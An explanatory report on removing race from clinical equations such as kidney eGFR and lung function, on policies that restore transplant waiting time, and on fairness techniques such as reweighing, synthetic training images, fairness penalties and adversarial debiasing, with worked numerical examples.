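Near the limit of 20, the estimate without race was more accurate. Between 40 and 45, the estimate with race was accurate on average, and leaving race out underestimated kidney function by about 6 points. Part of this trend is probably a statistical artefact, because direct measurements also contain random error, and people selected for a low measurement tend to have estimates above it. The multiplier's true error near the limit may therefore be somewhat smaller than 5 points.

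Patients would have qualified sooner without the multiplier. Zelnick and her co-authors followed 1,616 Black patients whose eGFR was at least 20 at the start. Of these, 462 later fell below 20 when eGFR was calculated with the multiplier, and 589 did when it was calculated without it. The median time to reach that level was 13.9 years with the multiplier and 12.0 years without it.

Coots and colleagues defend the old equations as largely accurate for both Black and other patients. They argue that leaving race out makes Black patients appear sicker than they are, which can lead to wrong diagnoses and overtreatment, since doctors also use eGFR to diagnose kidney disease and choose drugs. They would rather policymakers who want more Black patients to receive transplants confront that trade-off directly than rely on an estimate that is too low. The direct measurements support their argument for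 patients with milder kidney disease but not for those close to the transplant limit.

A better blood test could make it unnecessary to choose whether to include race. Coots and colleagues report that a revised equation that replaces race with cystatin C, another substance the kidneys remove, is approximately calibrated across groups. But in Zelnick and colleagues' patients, an older equation based on cystatin C overestimated kidney function by 5.6 points, more than the creatinine equation with the race multiplier did.

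### Restoring lost waiting time

Changing the equation did not restore the years of waiting time that patients had already lost, so OPTN ordered every kidney transplant programme to review old records and correct the waiting times of Black candidates. Suppose a Black candidate's waiting time began when she started dialysis in June 2021. A blood test from September 2019 gave an eGFR of 21.4 with the race multiplier and 18.5 without it. She should have qualified in September 2019, so the programme can apply for 21 more months of waiting time.

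Sources give different dates for the start of this policy. The OPTN board approved it in December 2022, it took effect on 5 January 2023, and programmes had until 3 January 2024 to comply, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* and UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates*. A press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, places the announcement in December 2023. The abstract by Obayemi and colleagues gives July 2022, which is when the separate ban on race-based estimates took effect.

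Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the best real-world measurement of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 9 March 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). They studied 181,314 adults, 56,344 of them Black, who were on the waiting list between January 2022 and June 2025. By the end of that period, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21.2 years.

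The study used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a policy with the trend after it. A standard version fits this equation to the monthly data:

transplant rate = a + b × month + c × (1 after the policy, otherwise 0) + d × months since the policy

Here c is the immediate jump when the policy starts, and d is the change in the slope afterwards. HCPLive reports a jump of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.0. Their rate then fell by about 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate among all other candidates fell equally fast, so the decline probably had causes unrelated to the policy. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, a kidney specialist gives another explanation for the levelling off, that the policy made up for past unfairness and could do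 so only once.

Donor kidneys are scarce, so moving some patients up the list could deprive others of a transplant. The study found no significant change in the transplant rate among other candidates. If every extra transplant had been taken from them, their rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings, because there are more than twice as many of them (5.3 × 31 / 69). The confidence interval for the change in their rate ran from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7. It therefore looks unlikely that all the extra transplants were taken from other candidates, but the data are consistent with a smaller loss. The total number of transplants also grew during the study, which may have reduced any loss.

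Khazanchi and his co-authors measured the effect of restoring waiting time, not the effect of the race-neutral equation alone. That equation became mandatory in July 2022, halfway through the study's "before" period, so the results do not measure how much sooner it gets new patients referred to a specialist. The comparison also uses only one year of data from before the policy, and anything else that affected Black candidates in January 2023 would look like part of the policy's effect.

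### Patients without old blood tests

Many Black candidates received no extra time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps Black patients* reports that fewer than one in three received any. The study's published totals give 37%, so the newspaper's figure is probably based on a different count of candidates. Jesse Schold's research found that 32% of Black candidates' listings gained time in the policy's first year, according to Glasgow (2026) in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*.

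Many patients cannot prove that they were eligible, so none of these figures is the share of candidates who were. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues examined the records of 274 Black candidates whom the national network had flagged for review. The hospital obtained extra waiting time for 109 of them, or 40%. Another 104 had no qualifying blood test in the hospital's records, and the remaining 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Two other hospitals obtained extra time for 26% and 54% of their candidates.

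Some patients had no early tests because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others had been tested elsewhere, and hospitals differed in how hard they searched for old results. Schold points out that people with better access to care probably have more of these results. The remedy may therefore have missed some of the patients the health system had served worst.

By June 2025, 7,484 of the candidates who had gained waiting time (about 35%) had received a kidney transplant, and some of them would have received one without the extra time.

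### Lung tests and dialysis ratings without race

In a lung-function test, a patient blows into a spirometer, and doctors compare the volume of air with the volume predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations from 2012 also adjusted the predicted volume for race. Suppose a Black woman breathes out 2.7 litres. If the race-based equation predicts 3.2 litres, her result is 84% of the predicted volume, which usually counts as healthy. If a race-neutral equation predicts 3.6 litres, her result is 75%, which counts as impaired.

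The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral lung function equations in April 2023, according to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*. Researchers have projected the effects of this change in the United States by applying both race-specific and race-neutral equations to survey data.

| Projected effect of race-neutral equations | Black people | White people |
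|---|---|---|
| Findings of impairment without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Adults whose lungs would disqualify them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Disability payments to veterans, per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

A lower lung-function result helps a veteran claiming disability pay but harms someone applying to be a firefighter. In an earlier experiment, surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from Black patients when they saw race-neutral results, which could spare some patients dangerous complications but deny others a cure. The totals in the table include people who may never take a lung test or apply for a job such as firefighting, so they probably overstate how many people the change will affect.

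The new equations ranked patients by risk about as well as the old ones, with AUCs differing by about 0.01 or less for outcomes such as breathing problems, hospital admissions and death. Dropping race works much like moving the threshold. Doctors find more true disease but also get more false positives among Black patients, and fewer of both among white and Hispanic patients. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found a similar shift at a clinic with diverse patients, where fewer Black patients and more white and Hispanic patients had a normal result.

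It is unclear how many of the new findings reflect real disease. The normal ranges in the race-based equations came from volunteers who seemed healthy. If unnoticed lung damage, from polluted air for instance, was more common among the Black volunteers, then the ranges for Black people included that damage as normal, and comparing Black patients only with those ranges would hide the same damage in them.

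Removing race can also change the ratings of hospitals and clinics. Medicare rates dialysis centres by comparing their patients' deaths with the number a formula predicts. A centre with 20 deaths looks better than average if the formula predicts 22, but worse if a formula without race predicts 18. Medicare's administrators stopped collecting some data on race and ethnicity in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026) reports that dropping race and ethnicity from the calculation could make thousands of centres appear better or worse even if their care stayed the same.

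### When race improves a prediction

Race can improve a prediction when another input is less reliable for one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied one such input, family history of bowel cancer. Doctors screen people earlier or more often if a close relative has had the disease, but many people do not know their family's medical history. The researchers used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white ones to report an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know". However, a slightly larger share of Black participants developed bowel cancer within ten years.

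The researchers trained one model without race and another that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The table gives the odds of cancer under the second model, relative to those of a white person of the same age and habits with no known affected relative.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| No known affected relative | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Reports an affected relative | 1.80 | 1.40 |

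A reported family history raised the odds by 80% for white participants and hardly at all for Black participants. The model without race could not represent this difference, and it underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, adding race raised the Black share from 66% to 74%, which could give more Black patients access to screening. However, the AUC among Black participants, which measures how well the model ranks them by risk, rose only from 0.608 to 0.611.

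Poor records may be only part of the explanation. Black participants who reported an affected relative did not have a higher risk. They should have had one if the only problem were that some participants did not know about an affected relative, so some reports may have been wrong or something else may have differed between the groups. Zink and her colleagues acknowledge that other factors may contribute, though their results persisted when they adjusted for education, income and insurance. They also warn that adding race can do harm in other settings, for example when a model is trained on a biased label.

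A more accurate score may also change little for patients. Coots and colleagues trained two simple models of diabetes risk on data from about 18,000 people. Both used age and body mass index, and one also used race. The model without race clearly underestimated Asian patients' risk and overestimated white patients' risk. But when a blood test was recommended at a risk of 1.5% or higher, the two models led to the same recommendation for 94% of people. The researchers estimated that adding race raised the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

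The gain was small because most of the people whose advice changed were close to the threshold, where testing has little net benefit. In the researchers' simple measure, the net benefit of testing someone is proportional to their risk minus 1.5%. Failing to test a person with a 1.7% risk therefore loses 0.2 units, about a fortieth of the 8.5 units gained by testing a person with a 10% risk.

This reasoning does not apply to kidney transplants. A patient whose eGFR is just below 20 benefits from being listed, because each extra year of waiting time improves the chance of getting a kidney, so small errors near that limit can matter a great deal. In lending, too, adding race to a model can make decisions less favorable to the group it identifies, as it did for Black applicants in the simulation of an online lender.

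### Race as a crude stand-in

Critics object that race is a poor measure of the factors that make patients differ. It is a social category, and a patient's recorded race may be self-reported or assumed by staff. Zelnick and her co-authors point out that a multiplier meant to account for muscle mass may not suit every Black patient, especially one who is frail from kidney disease. The lung clinic's patients included Black Americans and recent immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean, and a race-based equation treats them all alike.

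A group average can also mislead when a hospital uses a tool built on data from other hospitals. Coots and colleagues give the example of a heart failure score that predicts a lower risk of death for Black patients. The Black patients admitted to the hospitals that supplied its data may have had unusually good access to care. At a hospital that serves poorer patients, the same score could underestimate Black patients' risk and direct intensive care away from them.

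Developers can sometimes replace race with a factor it is a proxy for. The PREVENT equations for heart disease leave race out and can use a measure of deprivation in the patient's ZIP code. Their developers report that the predictions are well calibrated for Black patients. Switching to PREVENT from the older race-based equations would make about 17 million fewer US adults eligible for drugs to lower cholesterol or blood pressure, and the change would affect a larger share of Black adults than white adults. Losing eligibility isn't necessarily harmful, since the older equations overestimated risk in every group.

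Using race may also reduce patients' trust in a hospital. Someone who learns that a formula changed their result because they are Black may doubt the next result too, and doctors who see such formulas every day may come to believe that racial differences in health are fixed by biology. Coots and her co-authors accept that stigma and such beliefs are real harms, but nobody has quantified them. Where race adds as little as it did in the diabetes example, even a modest loss of trust could outweigh the benefit. The argument is weaker for bowel cancer, where leaving race out could lead to fewer Black patients being screened.

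### What US law asks of hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies it to tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule covers paper formulas as well as AI. It does not ban race or sex as an input, but since 1 May 2025 it has required hospitals and other providers to do two things:

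- make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that take race, sex or another protected characteristic as an input
- make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools

A hospital that still used race-based lung equations, for example, would have to know that it did. It could then switch equations or make sure its doctors understood how race affected the result. Runquist offers hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model.

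It is uncertain how strictly HHS will enforce these duties. The department still enforces Section 1557 itself. HHS (2026) announced in September that Duke University's medical school had violated it, but the case concerned admissions, not clinical tools. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under which HHS no longer uses disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so hospitals may now face more legal risk from a tool that uses race openly than from a race-blind tool that works badly for one group.

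## Changing the training data

Developers can change the examples a model learns from by collecting more examples from a group, counting existing ones more or less heavily (reweighing), copying or dropping some of them (resampling), or generating artificial ones. They usually need to know which group each person belongs to when preparing the data, but the finished model does not take group membership as an input.

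### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, makes the recorded outcome equally common in every group. Each person in group a with outcome y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the share of people who would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. During training, the program multiplies each person's contribution to the model's total error by the weight for their combination.

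Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers. In group A, 45 of 60 repaid, and in group B, 20 of 40 did, so 65% repaid overall. The weight for group A's repayers is 0.60 × 0.65 / 0.45, or 0.87.

| | Borrowers | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 45 | 0.87 | 39 |
| Group A, defaulted | 15 | 1.40 | 21 |
| Group B, repaid | 20 | 1.30 | 26 |
| Group B, defaulted | 20 | 0.70 | 14 |

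After weighting, 39 of 60 borrowers in group A and 26 of 40 in group B count as having repaid, or 65% of each group.

Resampling can produce the same totals without weights. The developer drops six of group A's repayers and six of group B's defaulters at random, and copies six of group A's defaulters and six of group B's repayers. Preferential resampling copies and drops people whose scores are close to the threshold instead of choosing at random. A simpler version only evens out the group sizes, copying members of group B until there are 60 and leaving the repayment rates at 75% and 50%.

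None of these methods adds information, because group B's repayers are still the same 20 people. That may be why giving smaller groups extra weight did not meaningfully narrow the accuracy gap in Blattner and Nelson's credit data.

### What reweighing does to calibration

If the difference in repayment is real, reweighing makes the scores less accurate. The true default rates in the example are 25% in group A and 50% in group B, but both are 35% in the weighted data. A model that can infer group membership from proxies will therefore overstate risk in group A and understate it in group B.

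The size of the error depends on the weights. They multiply the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) by 1.40 / 0.87, or 1.6, in group A and by 0.70 / 1.30, or 0.54, in group B. If a borrower from each group has a true default risk of 10%, a model that fits the weighted data closely and can identify their groups estimates the risk at 15% for the borrower from group A and 6% for the one from group B. A lender with a threshold of 12% refuses the first borrower and approves the second, though they are equally risky. The error is smaller when the inputs reveal less about group membership. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group would remove it, but would also undo most of what reweighing achieved.

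Bakker and colleagues found that US credit scores already understate Black people's risk of falling behind on payments. Reweighing by race would probably increase that error, although it would also raise approvals.

Reweighing is easier to defend when the recorded difference comes from errors in the data. If the lender wrongly recorded some of group B's repayers as defaulters, group B's true repayment rate may be closer to 65% than to 50%. But reweighing doesn't identify which records are wrong, so a borrower wrongly recorded as a defaulter still counts as one, with a weight of 0.70.

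### Weights in a hospital readmission model

In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) tested a different kind of weight on a model that predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. Each group's weight is its share of a target population divided by its share of the data, so a group that makes up 15% of the population and 10% of the records gets a weight of 1.5. Unlike reweighing, this leaves the outcome rate within each group unchanged. The corrected model also received new inputs showing which information was missing from a patient's record. The researchers planned further stages to deal with proxies and changes over time but did not carry them out.

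The table compares the two models on 20,203 hospital stays. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a readmission, 0 otherwise), so lower is better.

| | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between racial groups in the share flagged | 20.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Lowest group's share of readmissions found, divided by the highest group's | 0.44 | 0.29 |
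| AUC | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.213 |

The corrected model came closer to demographic parity but appeared to move further from equal opportunity. The equal opportunity result is uncertain because some groups had few readmissions and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected model's ratio runs from 0.10 to 0.55. In a second dataset, of artificial Medicare claims, the gap in the share flagged grew from 69 to 73 percentage points.

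The corrected model was poorly calibrated despite its lower Brier score. Only 11% of the stays led to a readmission, so a model that gave every patient an 11% risk would have scored about 0.10, better than either model. Both models probably scored worse than this because their training settings gave readmissions extra weight, which pushes predicted risks up. The corrected model's calibration slope, which should be 1, also ranged from 1.48 to 3.90 across subgroups. A slope above 1 means that the predictions differ too little between high-risk and low-risk patients.

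### Deciding which data to collect

Collecting new examples adds information, but it is expensive and will not help if the label is wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* introduces AEquity, a method for determining from a small sample whether a developer needs more data or a different label.

The method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short summary and then rebuilds the record from it. The rebuilding error falls as the network trains on more records. From the shape of that curve, AEquity estimates how many records the network needs to learn a group's patterns. It reports the answer on a scale where one extra unit means twice as many records. The developer then makes three comparisons:

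1. For each possible label, compare the values for the two groups. A large difference suggests that the label means different things in the two groups, so the developer chooses the label with the smallest difference.
2. Calculate a value for both groups combined. If it is lower than either group's own value, records from one group help the network learn about the other, and the developer collects equal numbers from both.
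3. If the combined value is higher than a group's own, the developer concentrates on the group with the higher value, whose patients are harder to learn about.

The researchers tried the label comparison on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. Among high-risk patients, AEquity's values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost, equivalent to one group needing about 39% more records. The difference was close to zero when the label was chronic conditions. By AEquity's measure, the better label was therefore the one that had selected the most Black patients in the original study. A small difference does not prove that a label is right, because if doctors had missed disease in both groups, the records could be equally easy to learn and still be wrong.

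For each of nine chest X-ray findings, the researchers used AEquity to choose 30,000 images from an existing collection. This narrowed the AUC gap between white and Black patients by between 29% and 96.5%. The table shows five of the findings, with the reductions calculated from unrounded values.

| Finding | AUC before (white / Black) | AUC after (white / Black) | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
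| Enlarged heart | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Consolidation (fluid or other matter filling the air spaces) | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 29.0% |

The percentages make some of these results look better than they are. The 96.5% reduction closed a gap of only about 0.01. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients (levelling down), and for consolidation the model got worse for both groups. The clearest success was atelectasis, where the AUC rose by 0.05 for Black patients and did not fall for white patients.

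Results were weaker with a larger and more accurate model, a vision transformer. Its three largest gaps barely changed, with the pneumothorax gap, for example, going from 0.074 to 0.070. For four of the nine findings, AEquity recommended keeping the original mix of patients, so nothing changed.

The decision rule also needs more testing. In survey data used to predict death within five years, the published values were 7.0 for white participants and 6.6 for Black participants, so the rule would favour collecting more data from white people. The researchers prioritised Black participants instead. They report that the AUC gap fell by up to 80%, but they had also changed the label from death within one year to death within five. In all these tests, they selected from existing records. A hospital that had to recruit new patients would face higher costs, and possibly distrust among groups whom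 medical researchers have mistreated.

### Generating synthetic images

When a hospital cannot find enough patients from a group, it can generate artificial images of them. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, provided influential early evidence for this approach. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic images, to produce images showing a requested diagnosis and, in some experiments, a requested group.
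2. They generated new images, keeping the original mix of diagnoses. When they controlled the group as well, they asked for equal numbers from each.
3. They trained a diagnostic model on the real and synthetic images together.

For chest X-rays, the researchers trained a model on images from Stanford and tested it on images from the US National Institutes of Health. Compared with a model trained on real images alone, the average AUC was 5.2% higher and the gap between the sexes was 44.6% smaller. On Stanford's own images, the gap between racial groups was 31.7% smaller. The generator in these experiments received only the diagnosis, so the gaps narrowed without the researchers balancing the synthetic patients by sex or race.

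In dermatology, the researchers created a shortage by keeping at most 100 training images from one sex. Copying those images narrowed the gap between the sexes only slightly. Adding synthetic images narrowed it much more and increased the share of high-risk conditions found in a set of Australian photographs by 63.5%. The generator had already trained on unlabelled photographs from the Australian source, which gave it an advantage. In an earlier version of the paper, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) also had synthetic skin images rated by three dermatologists, who judged only half good enough to diagnose from.

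More recent studies have found that synthetic images work better in a separate first stage of training (pretraining) than mixed with real ones. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, generated 565,154 chest X-rays from about 67,000 real ones. For each real X-ray, they requested images of the findings in its report for male and female patients of four racial groups. This made each disease about equally common in every group, much as reweighing does. They then trained either on a mixture of synthetic and real images or on the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards.

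Across images from five institutions, pretraining raised the average AUC by 6.5% and mixing by 2.7%. Pretraining also reduced the gap in underdiagnosis rates between the best-served and worst-served groups by an average of 19.3%. But large gaps remained. In the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, the gap between groups defined by sex and age fell only from 61 to 52 percentage points. Models trained on synthetic images alone, or on a mixture, had smaller underdiagnosis gaps by sex and age than the pretrained models, but also lower AUCs. The AUC gap by sex and race in MIMIC-CXR stayed at 0.149, and the AUC gap by sex and age in the Spanish collection, PadChest, grew from 0.295 to 0.315.

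Ibrahim and colleagues, who also used synthetic images for audits, found a much larger advantage for pretraining in models that detect COVID-19 on chest CT images. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) for ten groups defined by sex and age.

| Training data | Average across groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic images, mixed | 0.696 | 0.157 |
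| 40,000 synthetic images, then 585 real ones | 0.805 | 0.524 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic images, mixed | 0.852 | 0.31 |

Mixing synthetic images with real ones gave higher average accuracy than training on real images alone only when there were about 20,000 or more real images. With 500, the synthetic images outnumbered the real ones 80 to 1, and the researchers suggest that there were too few real images to correct the generator's mistakes. Training on the real images last adds a separate step in which those mistakes can be corrected. Pretraining on equal numbers of synthetic images from every group worked better than matching the demographic mix of the real data.

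The researchers conclude that pretraining can achieve with 1% of the real images what ordinary training does with all of them. The 1% figure leaves out the 62,829 real images used to train the generator, which outnumber the diagnostic model's entire real training set. The researchers also appear to have tested the diagnostic models on those same images, which would favour any model trained on the generator's output. The comparison between pretraining and mixing is more reliable because both used the same generator.

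Adapting an image generator now takes less computation. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted one by training 2.4 million new parameters and leaving its original 860 million unchanged. They also report smaller differences between demographic groups after training with the generated images.

### Three corrections on loan applications

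*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) tested reweighing on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. It also tested adversarial debiasing, which penalises a model during training if a second model can predict applicants' groups from it, and a reject-option correction, which changes decisions close to the threshold. The lender did not record ethnicity, so the study combined postcodes and surnames to identify a disadvantaged group.

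| Model and correction | Adverse impact ratio | Gap in approval of creditworthy applicants | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reweighing | 0.67 → 0.85 | 16.5 → 8.6 points | 0.734 → 0.723 |
| Gradient boosting, adversarial debiasing | 0.61 → 0.84 | 19.3 → 10.4 points | 0.783 → 0.765 |
| Neural network, reject option | 0.58 → 0.81 | 20.5 → 11.2 points | 0.792 → 0.774 |

Reweighing raised the adverse impact ratio above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb, and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. The results do not show which correction is best, because the study applied each one to a different type of model. A lender choosing among these models might still prefer gradient boosting with adversarial debiasing, which had almost the same adverse impact ratio as the reweighed model and a higher AUC.

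There are good reasons to doubt these figures. The study reports that the original logistic regression approved 11.4% of the disadvantaged group and 17.1% of other applicants, and it calculates the ratio of 0.67 from those rates. But it also reports that the model approved 53% and 69% of the creditworthy applicants in the two groups. Since only 15.2% of all applicants defaulted, those rates would mean the model approved more than half of all applicants, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right. The paper also describes the model as well calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.162 is worse than the 0.129 it would have scored by assigning every applicant a 15.2% risk.

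### What refused applicants would have to change

Even if reweighing makes approval rates more equal, refused applicants in one group may have to change more about their finances to get a loan. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, studied this using four credit datasets and one income dataset. For each refused applicant in a sample, a program searched for a similar application that the model would approve, for example one with less debt, without changing the person's protected characteristic. The researchers measured the distance between the two applications as the average change across all inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, and calculated how much larger this distance was for the disadvantaged group.

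| Training data | Average extra distance for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.0076 |
| Reweighed | 0.0121 |
| Uniformly resampled | 0.0125 |

The extra distance was about 60% larger after either correction. In a model with 20 inputs, reweighing increased it from the equivalent of 15% of one input's full range to about 25%. Yet the same corrections often made approvals fairer. In logistic regression on Taiwanese credit card data, reweighing raised the approval rate for creditworthy women from 73% of the rate for creditworthy men to 91%.

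Preferential resampling seemed to do better than the other methods, leaving refused applicants in the disadvantaged group with fewer extra inputs to change, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also overcorrected in some datasets. In the Taiwanese data, it left creditworthy women with an approval rate 36% higher than creditworthy men's.

Cavus and Yardimci suggest that reweighing may move the line between approval and refusal into a region where the data contain few people from the disadvantaged group, though they did not test this. A change in who gets refused could also produce the result. For example, three refused applicants might be 0.02, 0.03 and 0.13 away from approval, an average of 0.06. If a correction brings each of them 0.03 closer, two get their loans and the third is now 0.10 away. The average distance among refused applicants has risen from 0.06 to 0.10,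 although all three are better off. Following the same applicants before and after the correction would show whether reweighing makes approval harder to reach.

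## Changing the training objective

Developers can also leave the examples alone and change the training objective, the quantity that the training program minimises. Ordinarily this is the average loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ loss(prediction for person i, outcome for person i)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, n is the number of people, and the loss grows as a prediction moves away from the recorded outcome. A model whose errors all fall on one group can have the same average loss as one whose errors are spread evenly.

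Developers can penalise gaps between groups, train the model to hide group membership, or minimise the loss for whichever group has the highest loss. As with reweighing, they need to know people's groups only while building the model.

### Penalties and constraints

A fairness penalty adds a term to the objective:

L(θ) + λ × gap(θ)²

A developer can train a model to minimise loss + λ × gap², where the gap is the difference between groups in false negative rates, wrongful refusal rates or any other measure the developer wants to equalise, and λ sets how heavily the gap is penalised. Suppose one version of a model has a loss of 0.30 and a gap of 20 percentage points (0.20), and another has a loss of 0.32 and a gap of 5 points (0.05). With λ = 1, the totals are 0.340 and 0.3225, so training favours the version with the smaller gap. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.304 and 0.320, so training favours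 the version with the lower loss.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The program takes a batch of examples and calculates the average loss.
2. It calculates the gap between groups within the batch.
3. It adjusts θ slightly in the direction that lowers the total.
4. It moves on to the next batch, and stops when the total no longer falls on data held back for checking.

With a threshold of 0.50, raising a score from 0.31 to 0.33 changes no decision, so the error rates stay the same and can't be used to work out which way to adjust θ. Developers therefore replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve when calculating the gap. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) used a curve that counts a score of 0.31 as about 0.35 of a flag and 0.33 as about 0.36. They added an equalized-odds penalty to models that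 clean up noisy X-rays and MRI scans before a diagnostic model analyzes them. The penalty had little effect on the diagnostic model's gaps, and neither did using images from smaller groups more often in training.

Small groups make the penalty unreliable. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025) used chest X-rays from Stanford. Black patients account for 7% of the images, and 18% of their images show an enlarged heart. A batch of 64 images would contain four or five from Black patients, and on average fewer than one of those would show the condition. The measured gap would therefore vary widely from batch to batch.

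Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, set a limit on each gap instead of a fixed penalty. They look for a model Q that minimises

error(Q) + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ(Q) − ε)

where ε is the largest gap allowed and each limit k has its own price λₖ. The program fits an ordinary model, checks which limits it breaks, raises the prices of those limits and fits again. A higher price makes certain errors more costly, such as wrongly refusing people in one group, so any learning program that accepts weighted examples can do the fitting. The result is a mixture of the fitted models, from which the software picks one at random for each new person. Two patients with identical X-rays could therefore get different answers, which a hospital would find hard to explain. A limit that holds on the training data may also fail on new patients.

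### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses two models. The predictor estimates disease or default, and the adversary estimates each person's group from the predictor's output or from its features, the list of numbers into which a network converts an image. The predictor's objective is

L(prediction) − λ × L(adversary)

so its total falls when the adversary's errors grow. Rocha and Krohling (2026), in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, measure the adversary's error with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. If the adversary gives a woman's record a 90% probability of being a woman's, its loss is 0.11. If it can do no better than 50%, its loss is 0.69.

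Each round of training first updates the adversary to predict patients' groups more accurately, then updates the predictor to diagnose more accurately and make the adversary's task harder. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) showed that the adversary's inputs determine which definition of fairness the method aims for. An adversary that receives only the prediction pushes the model toward demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, it pushes the model toward equalized odds, because the score can then reveal a sick patient's group only if sick patients in different groups get different scores.

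Demographic parity conflicts with accurate prediction when a disease is more common in one group, so training against an adversary that isn't given the true outcome rewards the predictor for discarding information about the disease. Training can also fail to converge, since each update to one model changes the other's training problem. If the adversary is too simple, group information may remain in a form that only a more powerful model can detect. On the loan applications in the previous section, adversarial training narrowed the approval gap but slightly lowered the AUC.

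### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) made it practical to train neural networks with more weight on groups with higher losses in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. After every batch, the program multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η sets the speed of adjustment, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If two groups start with weights of 0.50 and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, then with η = 1 their weights become 0.40 and 0.60. The group with the higher loss therefore has more influence on the next update to the model.

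GroupDRO can fail when a large network memorises its training examples. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the method has no worst group to focus on, even if the network does much worse on new patients from one group. Sagawa and her colleagues found that GroupDRO needed unusually strong measures against memorisation, such as stopping training early. The method also gives the most weight to a group whose images are blurry or whose labels are wrong, even though more training would not lower that group's loss.

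### Inferring race does not prove using it

Much of the interest in adversarial training comes from the discovery that race can be predicted from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do, and obtained AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

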